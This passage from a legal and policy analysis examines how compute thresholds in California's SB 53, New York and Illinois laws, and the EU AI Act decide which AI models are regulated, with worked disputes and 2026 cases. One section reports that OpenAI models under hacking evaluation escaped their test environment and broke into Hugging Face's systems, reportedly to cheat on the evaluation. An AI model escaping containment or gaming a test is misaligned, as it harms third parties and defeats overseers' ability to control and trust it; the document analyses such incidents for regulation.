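The two undisputed parts add up to 9.73 × 10^25, just under the threshold. Adding the discarded work brings the total to 1.03 × 10^26, and adding the generated attempts instead brings it to 1.10 × 10^26. Either addition crosses the threshold, so the state has to win only one of the two disputes.

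The outside estimate was close, but partly by luck. The research group counted chip-hours unrelated to the model, assumed too low a utilization rate, and left out reinforcement learning.

The developer's expert would argue that the court should reject the extra 5 percent. The expert would say that generating attempts is using a model, not training it, because no parameters change. The expert would also argue that the discarded steps did not affect the final model and that the simple formula is the accepted method.

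The argument about discarded steps is good. The one about generated attempts is weaker, because SB 53 counts "computing for" reinforcement learning, which can't work without the attempts. The state also doesn't need the 5 percent. The total with generated attempts is still about 1.05 × 10^26 under the simple formula, even without the discarded steps.

Suppose the state's lawyers estimate a 65 percent chance of winning on the generated attempts and a 40 percent chance on the discarded work. If the two rulings are independent, the developer has a 21 percent chance of winning both (0.35 × 0.60), so the state has a 79 percent chance of proving that the model passed the threshold. The rest of the state's case is straightforward because the revenue is public and the documents are missing.

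If the court finds that the model was trained with 1.10 × 10^26 operations, the developer could owe up to $1 million for the missing framework and up to another $1 million for the missing transparency report. The $2 million total would be less than 0.07 percent of its 2026 revenue. The state could ask for more, because SB 53 doesn't specify whether a missing document counts as one violation or as a new violation each day.

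The finding on compute might be more useful to the state than the money. California could cite it in later suits against the developer. New York and Illinois might also be able to rely on it for the same model, because their compute definitions are nearly identical and the developer would already have had a full chance to contest the compute figure.

### If the logs are missing

SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep records of their compute, so a developer does nothing wrong if it deletes old logs under an ordinary storage policy before anyone raises the issue. Its duty to preserve logs begins at the latest when it receives a subpoena, and probably earlier if it has good reason to expect a lawsuit.

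Suppose the developer in the example had deleted the logs of generated attempts in June 2027, a month after the subpoena arrived. A California judge or jury that found the deletion intentional could infer that the logs would have hurt the developer's case. New York courts can allow a similar inference even when the destruction was negligent, if the other side shows that the records were relevant. The court could also impose sanctions.

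The inference doesn't establish how much computation is missing, so the state would still need some evidence of the amount. In this case, it would need to show that generating the attempts took at least 2.7 × 10^24 operations, the gap between the undisputed total and the threshold. The engineer could testify about how many chips generated attempts and for how long, and the state's expert could use that to calculate a range. If the low end of the range was 6 × 10^24 operations, the state could probably prove that the threshold was crossed without the missing logs.

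A developer might also keep its logs but offer the court only a summary. Under California's evidence code, courts should distrust weaker evidence from a party that could have produced stronger evidence. A one-page memo stating that the model took 9.7 × 10^25 operations would therefore carry little weight if the developer could have supplied the configuration files.

### Whether a false denial is itself a violation

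The spokesperson's statement in the example was wrong, but it may not have violated SB 53, which bans false statements only about catastrophic risk and the developer's own framework. The company had no framework to misdescribe, and a claim about compute is not obviously a claim about risk. Saying that the model was "too small to pose a catastrophic risk" might have violated the ban, but the company could still rely on the exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

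New York and Illinois have the same rule on false statements. Both also impose daily fines for false information in a disclosure statement, which New York sets in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. These fines are of little use against a company that denies it is covered, because such a company usually files nothing.

General laws against deception and fraud may cover more conduct. The claim could be a deceptive business practice if the developer used it to win customers, and securities fraud if the developer made it to investors. New York's section 63(12) is especially useful to the state because its definition of fraud doesn't require proof that the company meant to deceive.

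An investigation makes lying much riskier because California's attorney general can send a company written questions and require answers under oath. A company that had only told reporters that its model was exempt would then have to repeat the claim under penalty of perjury. A short set of questions about compute may therefore be the attorney general's most effective first step.

### Cases so far

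As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public lawsuit that tests the 10^26 threshold. New York and Illinois could not have brought one, because their laws don't take effect until 1 January 2027. California has been able to sue since January 2026, and a confidential investigation could be under way.

Starting in 2027, California's attorney general must publish annual, anonymized summaries of whistleblower reports. The summaries will include only reports from the narrow group of employees that SB 53 covers, so they would not have to mention a cluster engineer's call about a miscounted training run.

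## Two tests of coverage in 2026

No court has ruled on the 10^26 threshold, but two events in 2026 raised questions about coverage. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and California's incident-reporting duty did not apply. In December, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 models with less compute than the state laws require for coverage.

### The Hugging Face incident

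Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that models OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and data. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that there were two models, reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on the evaluation. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and to the EU's AI Office.

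Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California said the OpenAI incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The incident may not have been serious enough to count as a critical safety incident. Alternatively, the models may have taken no more than 10^26 operations to train, in which case they were not frontier models and SB 53 required no report, whatever they did.

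### The definition of a reportable incident

The incident fits the definition poorly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and there are no reports of either, or of harm near the scale of a catastrophic risk. Quiroz-Gutierrez summarizes the duty as covering incidents that lead to injuries or damages, with a deadline of 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The statute is narrower, because ordinary damage to a company's computers does not trigger the duty.

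The best argument for a duty to report relies on the deception category, which requires no injury but excludes tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, not their honesty, and a break-in at a real company is more alarming than a solved exercise. But a model can escape a test environment without deceiving anyone. If the two models were frontier models, the state must have concluded that this category did not apply. That reading is defensible, but others are possible.

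The law's history also suggests that the definition was the problem. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that Governor Newsom should have gone with the earlier bill, according to Pho. SB 1047 also had a threshold of 10^26 operations, along with a minimum training cost. But it required developers to report a model that acted on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even when nobody had been injured. SB 1047 would have been more likely to cover the incident because of how it defined an incident, not because it covered smaller models. The state's own recommendations for 2027 include wider incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

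### Whether compute was also an obstacle

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued in a statement on 4 December that relying only on a compute threshold of 10^26 operations had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

If OpenAI's two models were below the threshold, that alone would explain why OpenAI had no duty to report. But OpenAI does not appear to have published their training compute, and according to the same report, McCandlish said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures. His statement is therefore weak evidence about these two models, unless OpenAI or the state told him more than they have made public.

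The table shows how the two conditions combine under SB 53 when a developer loses control of a model.

| | Nobody injured | Somebody injured |
|---|---|---|
| Model above 10^26 | Not reportable, unless the deception category applies | Reportable |
| Model at or below 10^26 | Not reportable | Not reportable |

Based on the public facts, the July incident belongs in the left column. Without the compute threshold, it would have been reportable only if the deception category applied. The main obstacle to reporting was therefore probably the definition of an incident, and the compute threshold may have been a second.

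OpenAI was probably a covered developer under SB 53. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for loss of control. The accusation makes sense only if OpenAI is a covered developer. But a covered developer can also have models too small to be frontier models, so the accusation does not show how much compute went into the two models that escaped.

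Under SB 53, OpenAI had to make the first decision on whether to report. The state's statement came afterwards and was not a formal ruling, since the law has no procedure for one. Pho attributes the statement to the state, and a likely source is the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports. That office's view would not bind a court or the attorney general.

A similar incident in 2027 would probably have the same result in New York and Illinois, because their definitions of a critical safety incident have the same four categories.

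### The same incident under the EU AI Act

Bastians and Herbosch argue that the incident was reportable under the AI Act, but that future ones may not be. Providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the AI Office. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

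This definition is wider than California's because an incident can qualify without physical injury. A break-in at a technology company could count as serious harm to property. If the models had read users' personal data, a regulator could also argue that the incident breached rules protecting fundamental rights. The EU's compute threshold is also much less likely to exclude the models, because it is a tenth of California's.

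The Act's wording also suggests how a similar incident could fall outside the duty. Suppose an unreleased model breaks out of a test and enters another company's spare server, where it reads no personal data, and the company repairs the server in an afternoon for €4,000. The harm would probably not count as serious, although the escape would be as much evidence of weak containment as one that caused more expensive damage. The developer could also argue that the model was a research prototype it had never placed on the EU market.

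OpenAI's disclosure to the AI Office does not settle these questions, because a company can tell a regulator about an incident without conceding that it had to. But the disclosure gave the Office a basis for the formal questions it sent in the autumn. In California, OpenAI's public disclosure led to no known official inquiry under SB 53.

### Anthropic's disclosure about Claude

The second test began in November 2026 with an article on a subject other than coverage. In it, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. He proposed that developers use pretraining loss to set common limits on the pace of development. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures.

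In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. He wrote that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high and that better algorithms had produced most of the recent growth in capabilities.

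According to IT之家, McCandlish made the same points that day and added that some of the models had used far less than 10^26. He acknowledged that the disclosure would hurt Anthropic somewhat competitively, since developers usually keep such figures secret, but thought the issue was too important to keep them secret any longer. He also said that a threshold of 10^25 would probably bring more Claude models under regulation. Several of them therefore presumably used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, above the EU threshold but below the states'.

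The disclosure undermines SB 53's assumption that models below the threshold trail the leaders. In its findings, reproduced by AGORA, the legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that it might then need to pass more legislation. But some of the Claude models below the threshold were among the leaders.

### What Anthropic did not disclose

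Kaplan and McCandlish gave no total for any individual model. "Most" also allows for several models above the threshold, and these may be the most capable ones. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov suggests that Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, used more than 10^26 operations, and that Claude Opus 5.5 probably did too. He thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used fewer. *My picture of the present in AI*, also on LessWrong, includes a calculation that Mythos was plausibly large enough to make good use of 10^27 operations. These are outsiders' guesses that Anthropic has not confirmed.

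Anthropic has not published its accounting method either. backslashN notes that McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training, which settles one of the larger uncertainties. It remains unclear whether Anthropic counted the compute used to generate attempts in reinforcement learning, produce synthetic data, or repeat work after faults. These choices would rarely affect coverage for a model at 4 × 10^25 operations, but they could for one at 9.5 × 10^25.

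How a developer counts compute across successive versions could matter even more. Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then releases three updates, each made by training the previous version with another 1.2 × 10^25. Under SB 53, the totals are 8.2 × 10^25, 9.4 × 10^25 and 1.06 × 10^26, so the third update is a frontier model. If the developer counted only the new compute in each update, all four releases would appear below the threshold. Nothing suggests that Anthropic counted this way. But Nesov thinks the company probably continues pre-training between some versions, so its figures can't be compared with the legal threshold until it explains how it counts compute across versions.

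### How outside estimates changed

Before the disclosure, Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the state threshold. He had assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens. The standard formula gives:

6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26

Afterwards, he suggested that the models might have about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens:

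6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

The second estimate is about a quarter of the first and falls below the threshold. Halving the tokens per parameter halves the compute. Cutting the parameters by 31 percent roughly halves it again, because a smaller model needs fewer operations per token and, at a fixed ratio, is trained on fewer tokens. Someone who follows these models closely found both sets of assumptions plausible and changed them only because Anthropic had published new information.

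In an earlier, similar case, Anthropic contacted a writer after publication to explain that Claude Sonnet 3.7 would not count as a 10^26 model, according to a note on Willison's blog (2025). The company said the model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and that later models would be much bigger. That cost is consistent with the correction, since $30 million would pay for about 4.3 × 10^25 operations at the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used.

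According to IT之家, McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If that is true, outside estimates that assume average efficiency would be too high for Anthropic but might be about right, or too low, for other developers.

### When only some models are above the threshold

Even if most Claude models are exempt, Anthropic itself very likely isn't. Its revenue is far above $500 million, so under the definitions reproduced by the California Department of Technology, a single frontier model would make it a large frontier developer. Its models below the threshold would still fall outside many of the duties:

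| Duty under SB 53 | Models it covers |
|---|---|
| Framework on catastrophic risk | Frontier models; the developer may choose to include others |
| Transparency report on release | Frontier models only |
| Critical safety incident reports | Frontier models only |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Frontier models only |
| Whistleblower protection | All of the developer's foundation models, if the danger is catastrophic |

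Suppose a developer has a flagship model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and a cheaper one trained with 8 × 10^25 that performs nearly as well. If a model escaped from a test and someone was injured as a result, SB 53 would require the developer to report it if the model was the flagship, but not if it was the cheaper one. This is the situation McCandlish criticized, whether or not it is what happened in July.

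A developer can also comply voluntarily for its smaller models. It might publish a system card and risk assessment for every release, either as a matter of policy or because a single procedure is simpler. Customers and researchers would get the same information as if publication were required, but the state could enforce the duty only for the flagship. The developer could stop publishing risk assessments for a smaller model without breaching any transparency duty. Its framework might still require them, but the developer could argue that SB 53 makes the framework binding only for frontier models.

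This also makes accusations like the Midas Project's harder to assess, because a watchdog that finds a risk assessment missing may not be able to tell whether the developer broke the law or only departed from its usual practice.

### Who could correct the record

Anthropic corrected the public estimates voluntarily, since SB 53 did not require it to disclose compute figures. California had no figures of its own to publish. If the company had said nothing, people would have continued to assume that the law covered models it may not cover. A developer whose model outsiders wrongly believed was exempt would have had less reason than Anthropic to speak up.

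The Department of Technology's review of the definitions is due four weeks after Anthropic's disclosure. Under Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department must consider whether outsiders can verify coverage. Judging by the Claude estimates, this is hard to do under the present definition.

If Anthropic filed its EU notices on time, the AI Office had confidential compute estimates for some of these models before the public learned that most were below 10^26.

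## How each design handles a disputed model

Suppose three companies each finish a language model in 2027. Each company sells in the EU and throughout the United States, had $2 billion in revenue in 2026, and has never trained a larger model. The borderline model took 9.6 × 10^25 operations to train according to its developer, and 1.2 × 10^26 according to a critic. The efficient model took 8 × 10^24 but performs about as well as the best models on the market. The trailing model took 3 × 10^25 and performs clearly worse than the best models.

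### The borderline model

Suppose the developer's technical report lists 9.6 × 10^25 operations for training the model and 2.4 × 10^25 for generating private synthetic data for it. The developer and the critic, a research group, accept both figures, but the developer interprets the law as counting only the first, while the critic interprets it as counting both.

In the EU, this disagreement doesn't affect whether the model is covered, because both figures are about ten times the presumption's threshold. The developer had to notify the Commission before training began. It should have reported 1.2 × 10^26 in that notice, because the Commission counts private synthetic data.

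In the states, the developer relies on its own figure, publishes no framework and has no duties. The critic can publish its calculation or complain to an attorney general, but it can't sue for the statutory penalty or ask an official for a ruling. The question is settled only if an attorney general sues. A court would then have to decide whether generating data is part of training a model, which none of the statutes addresses. The court might not need a trial, because the two sides agree on the numbers, but two years would still be quick for the whole process, including the state's investigation and an appeal.

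### The efficient model

The efficient model's developer doesn't have to notify the Commission, although its estimated compute is close enough to the threshold that it could be questioned. If actual compute was 30 percent above the estimate, the total would be 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP and the presumption would apply. If the total is below the threshold, the Commission can still designate the model, but it would have to show that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact and give the company at least ten working days to respond. Until the Commission decides, the company has only the ordinary duties of a general-purpose provider.

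The Act sets no deadline for a decision. The best guide may be the five months the Commission allows itself for a market investigation under the Digital Markets Act, so a decision six months to a year after the first serious questions seems a reasonable guess. A court challenge could take another one to three years, but the extra duties would apply in the meantime.

The state laws don't cover this model because it used only 8 percent of the compute needed to qualify. An attorney general couldn't bring it under the statutes even with strong evidence that it could help someone build a biological weapon. LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, notes that in California the company also wouldn't have to report safety incidents involving the model.

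California's legislature chose to exclude models below the compute threshold. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists this exclusion among the changes that narrowed SB 53 in response to its opponents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by Laura Caroli for the think tank CSIS, quotes an abandoned clause on risks from less well-resourced developers and those significantly behind the frontier. Under that clause, the Attorney General would have proposed a response to the legislature, but covering those developers would have required new legislation. Caroli calls this procedure slower than EU designation, though more democratic. Read literally, the clause would not have applied to the efficient model's developer, which is neither short of resources nor significantly behind the frontier.

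### The trailing model

The trailing model's developer must notify the Commission and can attach arguments that the model should not be classified as posing systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof. If the leading models used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 17 times as much compute as the trailing model, and benchmark results show a consistent gap, the developer should probably win.

The extra duties apply until the Commission accepts the company's challenge, even if the model never belonged in the class. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the Commission's general rules of procedure apply to such a challenge. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission gave ByteDance an answer in about two months. An AI case could take much longer because there is no deadline and the Commission has no experience judging these arguments.

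The states exclude the trailing model immediately, at no cost to anyone, because it used 30 percent of the compute they require.

### Results

The times in the table are rough estimates, because no dispute of any of these kinds has yet produced a public decision.

| Model and system | Who decides | Who must prove the case | Duties during the dispute | Likely time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
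| Borderline, EU | Nobody needs to | Nobody | All systemic-risk duties | None | Covered |
| Borderline, states | A court, if an attorney general sues | The state | None enforced | Two years or more, or never | Uncertain |
| Efficient, EU | The Commission, then the EU courts if challenged | The Commission | Ordinary provider duties only | Six months to a year, plus any court case | Covered if the Commission acts |
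| Efficient, states | Nobody can | Nobody | None | None | Not covered |
| Trailing, EU | The Commission, then the EU courts if challenged | The developer | All systemic-risk duties | Two months to a year, plus any court case | Probably released |
| Trailing, states | Nobody needs to | Nobody | None | None | Not covered |

The EU can correct its threshold in both directions, by designating the efficient model and releasing the trailing one from coverage. The states can't do either, so they would have no way to release a mediocre model that had used 1.5 × 10^26 operations.

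Delay also affects different parties. The developer of the trailing model complies with duties it may not owe until the Commission decides. Delay in a state court case over the borderline model instead affects the public, which goes without documents it may be entitled to. The public also waits while the Commission considers the efficient model.

### Incentives

A company can avoid a compute threshold by stopping training just under it. Large cuts in compute usually make a model weaker, as Heim and Koessler argued, but a company that stops at 9.9 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.05 × 10^26 gives up only 6 percent of its compute. That is about two weeks of progress at the fourfold yearly growth they reported for leading models. The incentive is strong in the states, where the law no longer covers the company if it has no other frontier model. In the EU, a company that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 doesn't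 have to notify the regulator, but the regulator can still designate its model.

**Splitting or relabeling training.** In the EU, the European Commission treats a model as the same model even if the developer renames it or adds a later training stage. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's blog post, distilled and quantized versions also carry the original model's compute. (Quantizing a model means storing its parameters less precisely so that it takes fewer computing resources to run.) This is more likely to be right for quantized copies than for distilled models, because the Commission's annex excludes the compute used to train the original model from the distilled model's total.

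The state laws count compute from earlier training stages but assess each finished model separately. A developer could train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, keep it inside the company, and sell only a small model distilled from it. The law would not cover the small model, but it would still cover the developer, because the larger model is a frontier model even if nobody outside the company uses it. A company that distilled a competitor's model would not be covered at all.

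A borderline developer could publish a framework without being required to, to reassure customers or avoid a lawsuit. In California, full compliance would also mean sending the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models and reporting any critical safety incidents. New York and Illinois also require developers to file with an agency and pay a share of its costs, so a cautious company would pay more there and put on public record that it considers itself covered. In the EU, an unnecessary notice places little burden on the developer, and the public doesn't learn of it.

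The trailing model's developer could notify late so that it can attach the finished model's scores instead of a forecast, but the fine could be €15 million or more, so the delay isn't worth the risk. It would be better to notify on time with a forecast and send the real scores as soon as they exist, although the Commission might not have to consider them.

Disputing whether a model is covered gains time only for a company that has no duties during the dispute. The trailing model's developer does have duties during that time, so it gains nothing from delay. The efficient model's developer has none until the Commission designates the model, so it benefits from every month it can delay that decision, for example by disputing benchmarks. The borderline model's developer gains most. It can resist in the states until final judgment, by which time it may have stopped selling the model, and a few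 million dollars in penalties would be small for a company with $2 billion in revenue.

### Who bears the cost of errors

A law can burden a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. If it burdens a harmless model, the developer pays first, and its customers and the regulator bear some of the cost. Maldonado calls this a "compliance tax" and adds that it dilutes a regime meant for exceptional models. If the law misses a dangerous model, the harm falls on people who had no say in the classification and probably didn't know about it.

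These costs also affect who will correct an error. A developer whose model the EU covers by mistake has the motive and the evidence to object. When a law wrongly leaves out a model, only its developer has comparable evidence, and the developer has no reason to volunteer it.

According to Caroli, in May 2026 Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU presumption therefore covered about six times as many of the tracked models as the 10^26 threshold. The true numbers are probably higher, because many developers don't publish enough information for an estimate.

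In October 2026, the investor David Sacks objected that a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. Eighteen models is far short of that, but he was talking about the future. He is probably right that more companies would be covered over time, because a training run of that size cost about $7 million at 2024 rental prices, which many startups can afford. The EU's rebuttal procedure addresses part of his objection, though a startup still has to pay for the evidence.

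The acceptable amount of over-inclusion depends on what the duties cost and how well they work. Suppose they cost $3 million per model and cut the chance of a $1 billion accident by a tenth. Covering a model is then worthwhile only if it would otherwise have more than a 3 percent chance of causing such an accident. If the duties cost $300,000 and work equally well, the threshold falls to 0.3 percent, so cheaper duties justify covering more models. But the states impose lighter duties than the EU and cover fewer models. This makes sense only if disclosure does much less to prevent accidents than the EU's duties do, or if legislators put a high value on leaving smaller companies alone.

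### Whether designation is more accurate

In principle, designation should be more accurate than a fixed compute threshold, because the Commission can look at what a model does. But this applies only to models the Commission examines. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people just before the new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Epoch AI lists about 18 models above 10^25 FLOP, which leaves about two people per model if they did nothing else. Looking for efficient models below the threshold would be extra work.

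The regulator also depends on companies for information. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese business news report. OpenAI also informed the Office, but if Benifei is right about the order of events, the EU did not discover one of the year's most prominent incidents itself. An efficient model that a company used only internally would be even harder to find.

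The value of designation also depends on how often efficient models appear. The Reason Foundation says that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a company would need to be nearly five years ahead of its competitor to match a 10^26-operation model with 8 × 10^24 operations. Leads that long should be rare, although Anthropic's December disclosure suggests that progress is now faster and that some companies are much more efficient than others. Distillation is an easier way to make an efficient model, as Maldonado points out, because a small model can inherit much of a large one's capabilities.

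Rebuttal is likely to improve accuracy more often than designation does, because the developer does most of the work. Heim and Koessler support rebuttal because it lets a company drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. The EU design is probably more accurate, but for now mainly because it can exempt harmless models, and the EU has yet to show that it can also find dangerous ones.

### Whether self-classification is more certain

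The Reason Foundation credits California's thresholds with giving the law a clear and narrow scope, and it is right about the efficient and trailing models. But in the EU, the efficient model's developer can't know whether the Commission will designate its model, and the trailing model's developer can't be sure its rebuttal will succeed.

A developer near the threshold has no such certainty, because the states don't specify what to count. This problem may be fairly common. Reasonable estimates of the same training run differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, so it could be unclear whether any model between about 7 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26 operations is covered. If models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^25 and 10^27, about one in seven would fall in that range. The real share could be higher, since some companies will aim to finish just below the threshold.

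Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that no standard method for measuring training compute existed, but they didn't think the details were critical because compute was growing so fast. At fourfold growth a year, the gap between the borderline developer's estimate and its critic's equals about two months of growth. That is a good reason not to worry about the method when a threshold only selects models for a closer look, but not when the number alone determines whether a law applies.

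Writers who favor relying on companies mostly defend the laws' general approach rather than self-classification itself. Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute report that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is persuasive about safety practices, but it also counts against writing a compute threshold into a statute, since the threshold is itself a prescriptive rule. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report, proposes letting companies design their own risk management while governments check their claims. It lists several choices that California still has to make, including which companies the policies should apply to.

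Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, takes the opposite side in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. He argues that AI companies should be made to serve the public interest in their decisions. He is writing about more than which models are covered, and the state laws are not pure self-regulation, since a company that misclassifies itself breaks the law. But his concern applies to the borderline developer, which decides an open legal question in its own favor and may never have to defend its answer.

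The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a middle position, the common practice of pairing a definition in a statute with a more detailed one that an agency can update. A one-sentence rule on synthetic data in the agency's definition would let the borderline developer determine whether the law applied, without giving any official the power to designate models.

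### The same model under both systems

Coverage in one system has no direct legal effect in the other. Designating the efficient model in the EU would not make it a frontier model in California, and the trailing model's exemption in the states would not count against designating it in the EU. Complying with EU rules would not satisfy a state's rules either. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states let developers meet certain duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards, but it describes no similar provision for foreign standards.

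The indirect effects are larger, because a statement made to one regulator can become evidence for another. The borderline developer should report compute of 1.2 × 10^26 to the Commission and can report 9.6 × 10^25 to California, and both figures may be correct under their own rules. Without an explanation, the company appears to have changed its account. An EU notice sent before training can also cause trouble in California and New York, which count intended compute, because a forecast of 1.2 × 10^26 is written evidence of what the company intended.

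The simplest precaution is for the company to keep one record that lists each use of compute separately, including pre-training, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and discarded work. It can then calculate each total from the same entries and write down why it included or excluded each one. It should date every figure and say which law's counting rules it used. A press statement that a model is "below SB 53's threshold, excluding synthetic data" is much easier to defend than one that says it is "not a frontier model."

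Developers need to take the same care with claims about capability. If the trailing model's developer tells the Commission that its model is 15 points behind the leaders, its advertisements shouldn't promise frontier performance. The Commission could treat such advertisements as evidence against the rebuttal, and it can reverse its acceptance of a rebuttal that rested on misleading information. Every benchmark chart that the efficient model's developer shows customers helps the Commission make the case for designation.

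California, Illinois and New York define a large frontier developer so similarly that a company can mostly stay consistent by reaching one conclusion about its status and applying it in all three states. A company that registers as a large frontier developer in New York would struggle to deny that status in the other two.

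## Proposals to change the threshold or the decision-maker

In 2024, California's legislature voted to let a state agency change the definition of a covered model, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047. A year later, the legislature removed a similar power from SB 53 before passing it. Neither power would have let the state designate a specific model, as the European Commission can. By late 2026, a federal executive order had given an intelligence agency a role in deciding which models are covered, and AI companies were also asking for changes.

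### Powers that California dropped

The June 2024 version of California's SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Government Operations Agency (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). Until 2027, the bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing at average cloud prices. After that, the Division would have set the number of operations through yearly regulations, to cover the models most likely to enable critical harm. It would also have reset a separate threshold for fine-tuning a covered model, initially 3 × 10^25 operations.

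The Division could have narrowed coverage much more easily than it could have widened it, because it could not have changed the $100 million minimum. At the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler used, $100 million paid for about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. Training a new model with 8 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $56 million, so the model would have stayed outside the law however low the Division set the compute threshold. If real prices were twice as high, $100 million would have paid for about 7 × 10^25 operations, but that number would have risen again as computing got cheaper.

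State Senator Scott Wiener removed the Division in August 2024, in amendments that adopted several requests from Anthropic. The company had argued against letting the state enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred. The final bill kept the power to reset the compute threshold and gave it to the Government Operations Agency, subject to approval by an appointed board, but the bill was vetoed.

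Early drafts of SB 53 gave a similar power to the attorney general. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) says the legislature removed it to address opponents' concerns, in the same round of amendments that raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, and three other business groups opposed it unless amended. The committee does not record which of them objected to this power. One reasonable objection is that the attorney general would have both written the definition and sued companies under it. The legislature could have avoided that conflict by giving the power to the Department of Technology, but it asked the department only for a yearly review.

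### The federal executive order

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, comes closer to designation. It contains no compute threshold. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator.

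The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners.

Crowell & Moring summarizes the order as letting the NSA director determine which models are covered. The director clearly sets the threshold, but it is less clear who applies it to a particular model, because the order mentions only "the Federal Government" in that context.

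| | Executive order | EU designation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | The NSA director sets the threshold | The European Commission |
| Test | A classified benchmark of cyber capabilities | Seven published criteria, including capabilities and reach |
| Start of the process | The developer asks | The Commission acts on its own initiative or after an alert |
| Effect | Voluntary early access for the government | Binding duties, with fines |
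| Hearing and reasons | None required | At least ten working days to respond, except in urgent cases, and a reasoned decision |
| Recourse | No enforceable rights under the order | The General Court, and in some cases reassessment after six months |

The order could cover the efficient model in the previous section, trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, if the model was good enough at hacking. It would not cover a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but had ordinary hacking skills, regardless of its training compute.

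A developer that disagrees with a determination can decline to take part, since the order rules out using the framework to create a mandatory license. But refusing may not be safe in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models ten days after the order, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

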